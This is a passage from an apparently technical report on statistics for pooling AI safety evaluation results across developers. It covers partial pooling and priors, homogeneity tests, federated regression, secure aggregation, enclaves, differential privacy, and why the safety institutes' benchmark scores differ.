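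Another example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about 10 attempts per task. Four models produced 11,650 results. Most tasks had a success rate of 0% or 100%, so a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary from task to task, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. More reasoning effort improved the estimated success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and of o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

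The prior matters most in very small evaluations, which HiBayES is partly meant for. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains is half-normal (the positive half of a normal distribution) with a scale of 0.1 in log odds. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweigh it. But if the standard deviation were 0.1, the estimate for an evaluation with 20 questions and a 50% success rate would move 95% of the way to the common mean. The GAIA example has little data per task but a great deal in total, so it doesn't test the method on an evaluation that is small overall.

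The paper comes closest to pooling across developers in two remarks. It mentions developers as another possible source of variation, and it suggests that evaluators could store their results, either privately within companies or openly, for use as priors in later evaluations.

In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues analyse 22 AI models on three benchmarks using mixed models, which are regressions with random effects. Each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a common distribution. This suits generalised accuracy, their term for accuracy beyond the fixed benchmark, which needs a wider interval than accuracy on the benchmark itself to allow for the choice of questions. For generalised accuracy, the mixed model gave similar estimates to simple averages with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions.

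Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. According to NIST, AI models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but performance varied more from question to question on the tables, and repeated answers were less consistent on the logic problems. In a safety evaluation, the same separation would distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on many.

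Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use the shared distribution to extrapolate from a few trials per task. They assume that each task's success rate comes from a mixture of beta distributions (flexible distributions between 0 and 1) and fit the mixture to those trials. They checked the results against 80 recorded trials per task for 104 combinations of model and benchmark, all using reasoning problems. With 10 trials per task, plugging in each task's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.0 percentage points in the estimated chance of 60 successes in a row, and their method cut this to 4.9. Direct estimates were more accurate once the number of trials per task matched the length of the run being estimated.

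*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much shrinkage contributes by itself. Its basic formula, like the one above, gives each task type's own estimate a weight of τ²/(τ² + s²). The paper estimates the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from a 10% sample, or about 27 questions per type, and compares the estimates with the known results on all 9,324 questions. Separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Shrinking them towards a common mean barely reduced this error. It fell to 5.9 points only when the method also used earlier models' results on the same questions and the grouping of task types into benchmarks.

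A common mean is of little use when the things being averaged differ widely, and the gains came from information that predicted those differences. Developers might likewise do better by shrinking their estimates towards a prediction based on, say, a model's size or safety training. But fitting a regression to make such predictions requires data from many developers, and Kawano and colleagues had 34 task types to work with.

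In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) share less information between tasks. They use human labels from other tasks only to recalibrate an automated grader, then correct the result with human labels from the task itself. The confidence intervals therefore remain valid in large samples even if the tasks differ. Averaging the corrections across tasks would not keep them valid, because it introduces bias whenever the grader's errors differ even slightly between tasks.

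### With three or four developers, the prior does much of the work

Four estimates give very little information about how much developers vary. In the example with 5, 8, 11 and 16 failures, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to about 17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from full pooling to moving each estimate only 3% of the way to the mean. If τ were 3 points, equal to the standard error, DerSimonian and Laird's estimator would give zero about 32% of the time with four developers and 39% with three. An estimate of zero turns partial pooling into full pooling, even though nobody decided to pool fully.

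Medical statisticians often face this problem, since half of the meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library combine only two or three studies, according to *Likelihood-based meta-analysis with few studies* (2018). Friede and colleagues simulated data modelled on three small studies of liver transplants in children. They set the true τ to 0.75 in log odds, which they class as substantial to large, but three standard estimators put τ at zero in 45% to 52% of runs.

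As a remedy, they recommend a half-normal prior for τ, with a scale of 0.5 or 1 when the effect is a log odds ratio, such as the effect of Swahili in a logistic regression. In the simulations with three studies, the scale of 0.5 gave 95% intervals for the mean effect that contained the true value 94% of the time. The Knapp–Hartung method, which uses no prior and is a common correction when there are few studies, gave intervals more than twice as long. The prior also largely determines the conclusions about τ. For the real three-study data, the upper end of the 95% interval for τ was 0.9 with a scale of 0.5, 1.7 with a scale of 1, and 3.4 with a uniform prior.

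The same thing happens with the four developers. With a half-normal prior for τ, D's estimated failure rate is 11.7% if the prior's scale is 2 percentage points and 13.7% if it is 10 points. If the developers hold back any model with an estimated rate above 12%, D's model passes under the first prior but not the second.

With two developers, the analyst has to take τ almost entirely from outside their data. *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (2018) mentions a children's trial in which researchers borrowed from adult data and set the variance between the two by elicitation. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) reports that medical statisticians have no consensus on how to choose a prior for τ in general. Developers could make the choice less arbitrary by agreeing on a prior before they see one another's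 results and reporting how the answer changes under other priors.

### An unsafe model among safer ones

Shrinkage treats an unusually high failure rate as partly bad luck. That is right on average, but safety evaluations are meant to find the developers whose high rates are real. If μ and τ² are known, partial pooling reduces the error in a developer's estimate exactly when its true rate is within √(s² + 2τ²) of the mean, which is 5.9 points for the four developers. Under the model's assumptions, about one developer in ten is further from the mean than this and would get a better estimate from its own data alone. Half of those developers have unusually high failure rates, and therefore the most dangerous models.

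If D's model had failed on 14 prompts instead of 16, D's own estimate would be above the 12% limit, but partial pooling would bring it down to 11.4%. The four results would be more alike, so each would move 57% of the way to the mean.

A much worse model can also deprive the other developers of most of the benefit of sharing. If D's model had failed on 30 prompts, the common mean would rise from 8% without D to 13.5% with it. The estimate of τ² would also rise so far that each developer's result would move only 9% of the way to the mean, compared with 82% when only A, B and C are pooled. D's model would still stand out. Deeks and colleagues advise against dropping a study just because its result is unusual, and suggest reporting the analysis both with and without it.

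The usual statistical remedy is a prior with heavy tails, which allows for an occasional developer far from the rest. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) explains that a light-tailed prior always produces a posterior that is a compromise between the prior and the data, whereas a heavy-tailed prior has almost no influence when it conflicts sharply with the data. A robust mixture prior speeds up this loss of influence by adding a vague component with weight w, the prior probability that the outside data are irrelevant. The data then update that probability.

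*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) gives an example from a drug trial with six placebo patients. Eight earlier trials suggested a response rate of about 26%. If four of the six had responded, the prior based on those trials would have pulled the estimate from 67% to 31%. A mixture with equal weights on that prior and a uniform one would give about 55%. The approach extends to several sources. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) suggests giving each earlier trial its own probability of being comparable.

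Robust priors protect better against large conflicts than against moderate ones. Suppose D uses a mixture prior with half its weight on the other three developers' combined results, 24 failures in 300, and half on a uniform prior. If D's model fails on 20 of 100 prompts, the other developers' results have almost no effect, and the estimate is 20%. If it fails on 14, their results still lower the estimate to 11%, which is below the limit.

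No single discounting rule is best in all cases. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) compared a robust mixture with two power priors that treat a₀ as unknown. One, tuned to minimise the mean squared error, did better than the mixture when the current and outside data were compatible. The other, which uses a two-part prior for a₀, did better when they conflicted. The mixture's weight is also a matter of judgement, and *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes it as the degree of scepticism towards the outside data.

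A simpler safeguard is to report each developer's separate estimate beside the partially pooled one. Forest plots in medical reviews already do something similar, showing each study's estimate and interval above the combined result. Developers could then require a model to pass a safety limit on its own results as well as on the shrunken estimate. D's model with 14 failures would not pass. Under this rule, partial pooling could never clear a model that narrowly missed the limit through bad luck, so developers would benefit from it mainly in estimating shared patterns, such as the effect of language, and in deciding where to test further.

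## What each developer can compute alone and what it must disclose

The Chow test, the MSE test and partial pooling all compare one developer's results with another's. Developers have reasons to guard those results, because failure counts show where a model is weak, which is useful to competitors and attackers. No site can carry out the comparison with its own data alone, so Zhou and colleagues' description of their method as "simple checks executable on each site before any data transfer ever happens" is wrong if taken literally. In the remark after their main theorem, they state more precisely that the test needs coefficient estimates, the covariance matrix of the features, the noise level and the sample size from every site.

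### What A can work out before contacting B

Developer A can fit its own regression and compute its standard errors alone. It can also estimate the largest difference it could tolerate, called the break-even gap. This gap is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, so it depends on B only through B's precision, which A can guess from roughly how many prompts B ran. The table assumes that A has 100 prompts and that both failure rates are near 10%. Its last two columns are in percentage points. Using only its own data, A has a typical error of 3.0 points.

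| Prompts B ran | Break-even gap | A's typical error after pooling, if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

This calculation may let A decide early whether to pool. If B has only 30 prompts, A has little to gain even in the best case and may decide not to pool. The break-even gap is never smaller than A's own standard error, so if A has good reason to believe that the two true rates are within 3 points of each other, it can expect precision-weighted pooling to help whatever B's sample size. A can estimate the power of the test from the same guesses. With several coefficients, it also has to guess B's mix of prompts.

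### The least that one developer must disclose

A cannot work out alone how far B's coefficient estimates are from its own. Whatever A's estimates are, the Wald statistic W is zero if B's match them and can be very large if they don't. So without cryptography, at least one developer has to show its figures to someone.

With two developers, disclosure in one direction is enough. A sends B its coefficients, their covariance matrix, its noise level and its sample size, which for three coefficients comes to about ten numbers. B computes the statistic and replies. No raw data, such as prompts, responses or trial-by-trial grades, needs to move before the developers decide whether to pool. The Alzheimer's study was a partial exception, because the researchers used individual measurements from both sites to align the data before testing.

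B discloses more by reporting the value of W than by reporting only whether the MSE test allows pooling. Suppose A saw 10 failures in 100 prompts and knows that B also ran 100. If B replies that W is 2.12, A can work out that B saw exactly 17 failures, because no other count gives that value. If B replies only that the test allows pooling, A learns that B saw between 2 and 23 failures.

This protection ends when the two developers pool their results. If the pooled total is 27 failures in 200 prompts, A can subtract its own 10 and learn that B contributed 17. With only two developers, then, hiding the figures is useful mainly when they decide not to pool.

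### One exchange of sums for linear regression

For linear regression, developers can exchange a few sums and get exactly the result they would get from combining their raw data. Each developer computes X′X, X′y and y′y, where X is its table of features and y is its list of outcomes. If the regression has an intercept, the number of trials is already in the corner of X′X.

In the earlier example, A ran 50 English prompts with 3 failures and 50 Swahili prompts with 7. Suppose B also ran 50 prompts in each language and saw 4 failures in English and 12 in Swahili.

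1. A's X′X has the entries 100, 50, 50 and 50. Its X′y is (10, 7) and its y′y is 10.
2. Solving for the coefficients gives an intercept of 0.06 and a Swahili effect of 0.08. The sum of squared residuals is y′y minus the products of the coefficients with X′y, so S₁ = 10 − (0.06 × 10 + 0.08 × 7) = 8.84.
3. The same steps give B an intercept of 0.08, a Swahili effect of 0.16 and S₂ = 12.8.
4. Adding the two developers' sums gives X′y = (26, 19) and y′y = 26. The combined coefficients are 0.07 and 0.12, and S_C = 21.9.

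Without seeing any individual trial, the person doing the calculation gets a Chow statistic of F = (0.26/2)/(21.64/196) = 1.2, well below the critical value of 3.0.

Zhou and colleagues' list contains the same information in another form. Multiplying the covariance matrix of the features by the sample size gives X′X, and multiplying X′X by the coefficients gives X′y. These quantities and the noise level then give y′y.

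Medical networks and geneticists already work this way. *A distributed regression analysis application based on SAS software. Part I* (2018) describes software for hospitals and insurers that keep their records behind their own firewalls, and reports that such methods give the same results as analyzing the combined records, to within machine precision. *HASE*, a framework for genetic studies, exchanges similar matrices and keeps the statistical power of a pooled analysis. In *Secure multi-party linear regression at plaintext speed* (2019), each party compresses its data from one row per sample to one row per feature, so only the short final step of combining the compressed data needs cryptography.

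### Logistic regression and repeated exchanges

Safety evaluations usually require logistic regression. If every feature is a category, such as language or type of harm, developers still need to share only counts. *On the correspondence of deviances and maximum-likelihood and interval estimates* proves that collapsing individual observations into counts leaves the logistic coefficients and their standard errors unchanged. If a feature is numerical and can take many values, such as the number of turns, no short list of sums reproduces the combined fit exactly.

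Xiong, Koenecke and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data*, approximate it with a single exchange. Each site k sends its estimated coefficients bₖ and the curvature Hₖ of its log-likelihood at that point, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the coefficients move away. The combined estimate is

b = (ΣHₖ)⁻¹(ΣHₖbₖ)

Near its peak, a log-likelihood is almost quadratic, so the peak's position and curvature describe it well. Adding the quadratics and finding the peak of the sum gives this formula. For linear regression, the log-likelihoods are exactly quadratic, so the formula gives the same fit as analyzing the combined data. For logistic regression, Xiong and colleagues prove that the result is as precise as an analysis of the combined data when every site has many observations.

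Small evaluations may not meet that condition. Suppose A sees 5 failures in 100, B sees 15 in 100, and the regression has only an intercept. Adding the counts gives a pooled failure rate of 10%, but one exchange of estimates and curvature gives 11.3%. If both developers then report the slope and curvature of their log-likelihoods at 11.3%, the combined estimate falls to 10.1%, and further rounds bring it to 10%. SAS fits logistic regressions by repeating such steps until the estimates converge.

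Other one-round methods are designed for rare outcomes. One site computes a likelihood from its own raw data and corrects it with summaries from the other sites. *Distributed learning for heterogeneous clinical data with application to integrating COVID-19 data* found in simulations that such a method was more accurate than combining the sites' separate estimates when the outcome was relatively rare. *Advancing Interpretable Regression Analysis for Binary Data* reports high accuracy for a similar method with rare yes-or-no outcomes. *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm* applies the idea to counts that are mostly zero and finds a bias below 0.1% in every simulated setting. A developer with no failures has an infinite logistic estimate, so it could not contribute to an average of estimates, but it could contribute to a method of this kind.

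### The federated Chow test

Wu, Su and colleagues (2023), in *A Surface-Based Federated Chow Test Model*, published the calculation closest to the one developers would need. They studied whether the relation between shrinkage of the hippocampus and deposits of the protein tau differs among people with different versions of APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They had brain scans from 847 people, of whom 502 carried no copy of the high-risk version, 281 one and 64 two. To imitate a multi-site study, they randomly assigned these people to five hypothetical institutions.

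The test needs four regressions, one for each genetic group and one for everybody. The institutions fit each of them together in repeated rounds.

1. Every institution starts with the same trial coefficient w and computes its gradient, X′(Xw − y), which shows how its sum of squared residuals changes as w changes.
2. A central server adds up the gradients and sends the total back.
3. The institutions move w a small step in the direction that lowers the total sum of squares, and begin again.

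When w stops changing, it equals the coefficient from the combined data. The Chow statistic then follows from the sums of squared residuals. Wu and colleagues found significant differences between the genetic groups for hippocampal volume. They repeated the test for 60,000 measurements of the hippocampus's surface, correcting for the number of tests.

The study shows that a Chow test can run without collecting raw data in one place. It gives no evidence about when institutions should pool their data, because it compared genetic groups and filled its institutions at random, which made them alike by design. For AI developers, the groups to compare would be the developers. Each could then fit its own regression alone, and they would need to exchange information only for the combined fit.

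Linear regression doesn't require repeated exchange of gradients, and exchanging them hides no more than sharing the sums X′X and X′y. The gradient is X′Xw − X′y. With one coefficient, as in Wu and colleagues' regressions, gradients at two different values of w reveal both sums. With k coefficients, recovering them usually takes k + 1 rounds. Fienberg, Hall and Nardi (2011), in *Achieving Both Valid and Secure Logistic Regression Analysis on Aggregated Data*, make the same objection to methods that share intermediate values. Their protocol for logistic regression uses cryptography so that the parties see only the final result.

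### How much precision the summaries lose

*Federated Causal Inference* (Khellaf, Bellet and Josse, 2025) compares several ways to estimate the average effect of a treatment from trials at different sites. Its first theorem is that weighting each site's linear regression coefficients by its full matrix X′X gives exactly the coefficients from the pooled raw data, even in small samples. Each site must have enough observations to fit its own regression, and must send the matrix as well as its coefficients.

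Developers could instead exchange one estimated effect each, with its standard error, as in an ordinary meta-analysis. This can lose precision when the developers assign the treatment to different shares of their prompts. Suppose A has 90 Swahili prompts and 10 English ones, and B has the reverse. Averaging their two estimates of the Swahili effect gives a standard error about two thirds larger than a single regression on all 200 prompts with a common baseline. But the regression is more precise because it also compares A's Swahili prompts with B's English prompts, which is valid only if the two models have the same baseline failure rate. A regression with separate baselines doesn't use that comparison, so developers who would keep separate baselines don't lose this precision by exchanging estimates.

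Khellaf and colleagues also tested the methods on records of 8,097 patients with brain injuries at 13 sites. They kept the patients' real characteristics but simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect was about 0.37 for the linear outcome and 1.07 for the non-linear one.

| Method | Typical error, linear outcome | Typical error, non-linear outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled raw data | 0.073 | 0.078 |
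| Repeated exchange of gradients | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| One exchange of coefficients, weighted by precision | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| One exchange of effects, weighted by precision | 0.116 | 0.136 |
| One exchange of coefficients, weighted by sample size | 1.161 | 1.064 |

The gradient method matched the analysis of the raw data, as expected. Exchanging coefficients once gave an error about 60% higher, although under the theorem the coefficients should be identical. Some sites were very small, and a likely cause is that weights based on each site's own noise estimate differ from those in the theorem. In linear regression, developers can avoid this problem by sending X′X and X′y instead. These sums can be added even when a developer has fewer trials than coefficients and can't solve for its own estimates. Weighting by sample size did far worse and is hard to recommend for sites this small.

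If a regression forces datasets to share coefficients that should be estimated separately, no weighting method can correct the error. Xiong and colleagues used two databases of US medical claims to examine whether alpha blockers, a common class of drugs, reduce deaths among patients with acute respiratory distress. Inverse-variance weighting gave a combined coefficient outside the range of the two separate estimates. The databases differed in both their coefficients and their covariance matrices, and the effect of age had opposite signs in the two.

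The same thing could happen to developers. Suppose they measure every feature in standard deviations, and long conversations are mostly in Swahili in A's suite and mostly in English in B's, so the correlation between number of turns and use of Swahili is 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B. If both estimate that language has no effect, but the effect of turns is 0 for A and 1 for B, the pooled effect of language is −0.4. To avoid this, Xiong and colleagues combine only the stable coefficients and leave each site its own value for the others. Keeping a coefficient separate when it is equal across sites loses some precision but causes no bias in large samples.

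### What the summaries reveal

Zhou and colleagues' claim that exchanging their summary statistics has no privacy implications is doubtful even in medicine. Khellaf and colleagues warn that sharing covariance matrices can be impractical when privacy is a concern, and *COLLAGENE enables privacy-aware federated and collaborative genomic data analysis* makes a similar point about summary results from genetic studies.

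For a pass-or-fail evaluation, the summaries can be the figures a developer wants to protect. In the example with two languages, A's X′y is (10, 7), meaning 10 failures in total and 7 in Swahili. X′X gives the number of prompts in each language. If the features also marked each type of harm, X′y would list the number of failures for each type, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Sending coefficients and a covariance matrix instead doesn't hide these figures, since anyone can convert them back to the summaries.

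Even a single coefficient can reveal the counts. Suppose A discloses only that Swahili raises its failure rate by 8 points, with a standard error of 5.9, and that it ran 50 prompts in each language. The difference and the standard error both depend on the two failure rates, which gives two equations in two unknowns. The only solutions are 6% and 14%, which are the true rates, or 86% and 94%, which are implausibly high.

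Small categories can expose the results of single trials. If a category contains one prompt, its failure count reveals that prompt's grade. Health researchers often withhold small counts for this reason. *Racial, socioeconomic, and neighborhood characteristics in relation to COVID-19 severity of illness* censors every count below 11, following the practice of a US research network. The same rule would hide all of A's failure counts, since A saw only 10 failures in total.

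Withholding small counts can also fail to hide them if the totals are public. Hungary's statistical office suppresses counts of one or two, but *Temporal Trends, Seasonality, and Regional Inequalities in Perinatal Mortality in Hungary, 2000–2023* recovered some of them by subtracting the other published figures from the totals. Repeated disclosure can also reveal individual results. If A shares its sums, adds one prompt to its suite and shares them again, the difference between the two sets of sums reveals the new prompt's features and grade.

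Medical rules protect patients, whereas a developer mostly wants to protect its prompts and its knowledge of where the model fails. The risk of disclosing a small count therefore depends on the category's label. One failure in a category called "Swahili" reveals little, but an attacker could learn where to start from one failure in a category named after a particular pathogen. Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing on broad categories, but these also make it harder to see where their models differ.

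### Showing only the totals

Secure aggregation lets developers add up their figures without showing them to one another. Suppose developers A, B and C each ran 100 prompts and saw 10, 16 and 7 failures, respectively.

1. A picks a secret random number between 0 and 999, say 638, adds its own count and sends 648 to B.
2. B adds 16 and sends 664 to C.
3. C adds 7 and sends 671 back to A.
4. A subtracts 638 and announces the total, 33.

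If a running total passes 999, the developers subtract 1,000, so that the numbers B and C receive look random. *Real-time semiparametric regression for distributed data sets* (2013) proposes secure summation for competitors who want to fit a regression together. They see only the totals of X′X, X′y, y′y and the sample size. The method needs more than two parties, because with only two, each could subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's. It also assumes that everyone follows the protocol and enters true data. In the simple version above, A and C could together find B's count by subtracting 648 from 664.

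The totals are enough for the Chow test as well as the pooled estimate. Each developer computes its own sum of squared residuals, and another secure sum adds these to give the only other quantity F requires. Here the three sums are 9.00, 13.44 and 6.51, which total 28.95. The combined fit has S_C = 29.37, so F is (0.42/2)/(28.95/297) = 2.2, below the critical value of 3.0. W can also be computed from totals, so the MSE test needs no individual figures either.

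With only three developers, however, these totals reveal almost everything. A knows its own 10 failures, so B and C must have 23 between them. From the total of 28.95, A can also work out that the squares of their two counts sum to 305. The counts must therefore be 16 and 7, though A can't tell which developer has which. With more developers, there are more unknowns than equations, so the totals reveal less.

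### Showing only the decision

Cryptography can restrict the output further. *Towards practical privacy-preserving genome-wide association study* (Bonte, Makri and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to compute a chi-squared statistic from several centres' genetic data and reveal only whether it is significant. One uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The other uses secure multi-party computation, in which the parties work on random-looking fragments of one another's inputs.

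Encryption needn't make the statistics less accurate. *Secure bioinformatics* describes a random-effects meta-analysis under homomorphic encryption that gave the same pooled estimates, confidence intervals and between-study variance as the ordinary calculation. COLLAGENE's masking procedure also hides each site's summary statistics, using noise that cancels out of the combined result.

Secure enclaves achieve a similar result with hardware. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company running the computer can't read it. It also signs a fingerprint of the software it runs, which lets outsiders check the program before they send any data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Both inspect the program,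 send their bank balances to the enclave and receive only the answer. Two developers could run a homogeneity test in the same way and learn only whether to pool.

AI evaluators have begun to use enclaves for a different purpose, testing a secret model on secret prompts. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes private benchmarking through either an enclave or a trusted third party. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, a public model, on a public set of biology questions. The evaluation took under two hours.

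Trask and colleagues then did this with material that was actually secret, testing Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose owners keep part of it private. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights.

This arrangement still requires some trust. The cloud provider and the chip maker could defeat an enclave by working together. In the pilot, the evaluators could not inspect some of the code that ran the model because it was proprietary. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud and verified the enclave's signed report.

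A homogeneity test would be simpler to secure because its inputs are a few numbers and its program is short enough to publish in full, so there would be no secret code to inspect. The developers would still have to decide whose cloud to use. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, and the computing overhead is below 5%.

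Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and repeated tests reveal more. If A could run the test many times with different made-up results, it could find the points where the answer changes and use them to work out B's figures. Developers would therefore need to limit the number of tests. If the answer is no, they would need the logs of individual trials to explain why.

### Adding noise to protect single trials

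Differential privacy protects single trials by adding random noise to whatever a developer releases. Alabi and Vadhan (2022), in *Hypothesis Testing for Differentially Private Linear Regression*, give the standard definition. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one row and any set R of possible releases,

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R) + δ

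Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If δ is zero and ε is 0.5, changing the grade of one trial can make any release at most 1.65 times as likely, so someone who sees the release learns little about that trial.

A developer can get this guarantee for a count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. *Some examples of privacy-preserving sharing of COVID-19 pandemic data* adds such noise, with ε at 0.5, to a table of 998,262 US deaths by age and ethnicity. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of 2.8, which is negligible in a cell with thousands of deaths. But 100 prompts with a 10% failure rate produce about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 3, so the same noise nearly doubles the variance.

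Suppose two developers release noisy failure counts from 100 prompts each, their true failure rates differ by 12.7 percentage points, and the MSE test accounts for the noise. The last column uses a normal approximation to the noise.

| ε | Standard error of each released rate, in points | Chance that the MSE test allows pooling |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.0 | 36% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 68% |
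| 0.1 | 14.5 | 98% |

Noise also reduces the benefit of pooling. If the true rates are equal and ε is 0.5, combining A's exact result with B's noisy one lowers A's mean squared error by 35%, compared with 50% if B's result is exact.

Alabi and Vadhan built a private version of the F test for whether two groups have different regression coefficients, essentially a private Chow test. They add noise to the sums used to fit the regression, compute F from the noisy sums, and find the critical value by simulating data with equal coefficients and adding noise in the same way. In experiments with between 100 and 10,000 observations, the test wrongly rejected equality no more often than intended. As the sample grows, its power approaches that of the ordinary test. Power was lower in small samples, with stronger privacy, and when the groups differed in size.

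Their test doesn't reject equality if the noise makes the estimated variance zero or negative. This caution is sensible for a researcher who wants to avoid announcing a false difference, but it leads to more harmful pooling if developers pool unless a test rejects equality.

Alabi and Vadhan found that a private test based on ranks had more power than the private F test on small datasets. *Differentially private significance tests for regression coefficients* (2017) instead splits the data into separate parts, computes a t statistic in each, and adds noise to the average after cutting off extreme values. A developer with 100 prompts and 10 failures has too little data to split.

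Secure aggregation hides each developer's figures but releases exact totals, which can still expose a single trial in a small category. Differential privacy adds noise to hide the single trial, but leaves the developer's failure rate roughly visible because the release would otherwise be useless. Hiding the whole result of a 100-prompt suite with noise alone would take 100 times as much noise as hiding one trial, and at an ε of 1 the typical error in the developer's failure count would be about 141. Developers who want both protections could add noise once, to the securely computed total, which loses less precision than having each of them add noise separately.

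## Differences in test suites, prompts, graders and deployment

Summary statistics can show that two sets of results differ, but not why. In late 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The US institute measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the UK institute 94.8% and the Singapore institute 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

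### One model, three results

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard errors are about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points. If the institutes' errors are independent, Cochran's Q, which measures how far separate estimates scatter around their mean, is about 44, compared with a 5% critical value of 6.0 with 2 degrees of freedom. The test firmly rejects a common accuracy, even though the institutes all tested the same model. Partial pooling would have led to the same mistake, since DerSimonian and Laird's estimator gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points between the institutes' true values.

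The institutes traced the gap to differences in how their code extracted answers from the model's output and in how much text they let the model write. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2% and Q fell to 4.5 (p = 0.11).

The errors were not really independent, because all three institutes asked the same questions. A paired test allows for this by using only the questions on which two runs disagree. Suppose the US run got 48 questions wrong and the UK run 69, which matches their reported accuracies. Treating the runs as independent gives a Wald statistic of 3.9, barely above the critical value of 3.8. But if both runs got 40 of the same questions wrong, the US run alone got 8 wrong and the UK run alone got 29 wrong. The paired statistic is then (29 − 8)²/(29 + 8) = 11.9, which is much stronger evidence of a difference. Computing it requires both institutes'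 results on every question.

The institutes also needed raw data to find the cause, so they shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They would have seen that there was a problem from three accuracies and three standard errors alone, but not what caused it.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, the gap came from deliberate choices about prompting, not mistakes. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent time improving the prompt, and got a score of 82.7 out of 100. Singapore used basic instructions with four worked examples and got 77.5, while the UK used basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. The US figure is closer to the best the model can do, and the UK figure is closer to what it does with little help, so their average would not estimate either.

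### Later joint exercises

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) counted three published joint exercises by the network, including the pilot. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. The two later exercises therefore provide more evidence about languages, graders and settings than about whether separate testers agree.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested two open models in ten languages. Each language had up to 699 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups.

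Translation alone could change what a prompt tested. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Canadian team that graded the Cantonese responses noted that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so complying would count as a failure under one country's law but not under another's.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one part used 156 tasks per model and language, involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In the other part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two cybersecurity benchmarks. They started with the same baseline of 10 attempts per task and the same limits, then each varied different settings.

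The institutes analysed the combined results with HiBayES, the UK institute's framework for partial pooling. This is the closest published case to several organisations pooling their evaluation results, but the institutes had agreed on the models, tasks and baseline settings beforehand. Their statistical model has terms for the AI model, the benchmark and the settings, but none for the institute, so it assumes that the institutes' results are interchangeable given those terms.

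The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else Seah and colleagues varied. A higher temperature, which makes a model's responses more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. They suggest the effect differed because the two models' other sampling settings differed. Two models run at the same temperature may therefore not be tested under the same conditions.

### How much of an agent's score belongs to the model

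An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the variation in agents' results into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the task and their combinations. Their main data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. For the ranking of models on one benchmark, they define

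reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/t + σ²_MS/s + σ²_e/(ts))

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. σ²_MT measures how much the differences between models vary from task to task, σ²_MS measures the same for scaffolds, and σ²_e is the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would be the same with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

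Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and the noise is 3.3, its fixed value in a logistic model. With one scaffold and 100 tasks, the reliability is 0.49, and even infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Running 50 tasks through each of two scaffolds takes the same number of trials and gives a reliability of 0.64.

The real benchmarks showed the same limit. Their reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited number of tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Their reliability for ranking complete systems, each a particular model with a particular scaffold, was between 0.94 and 0.99.

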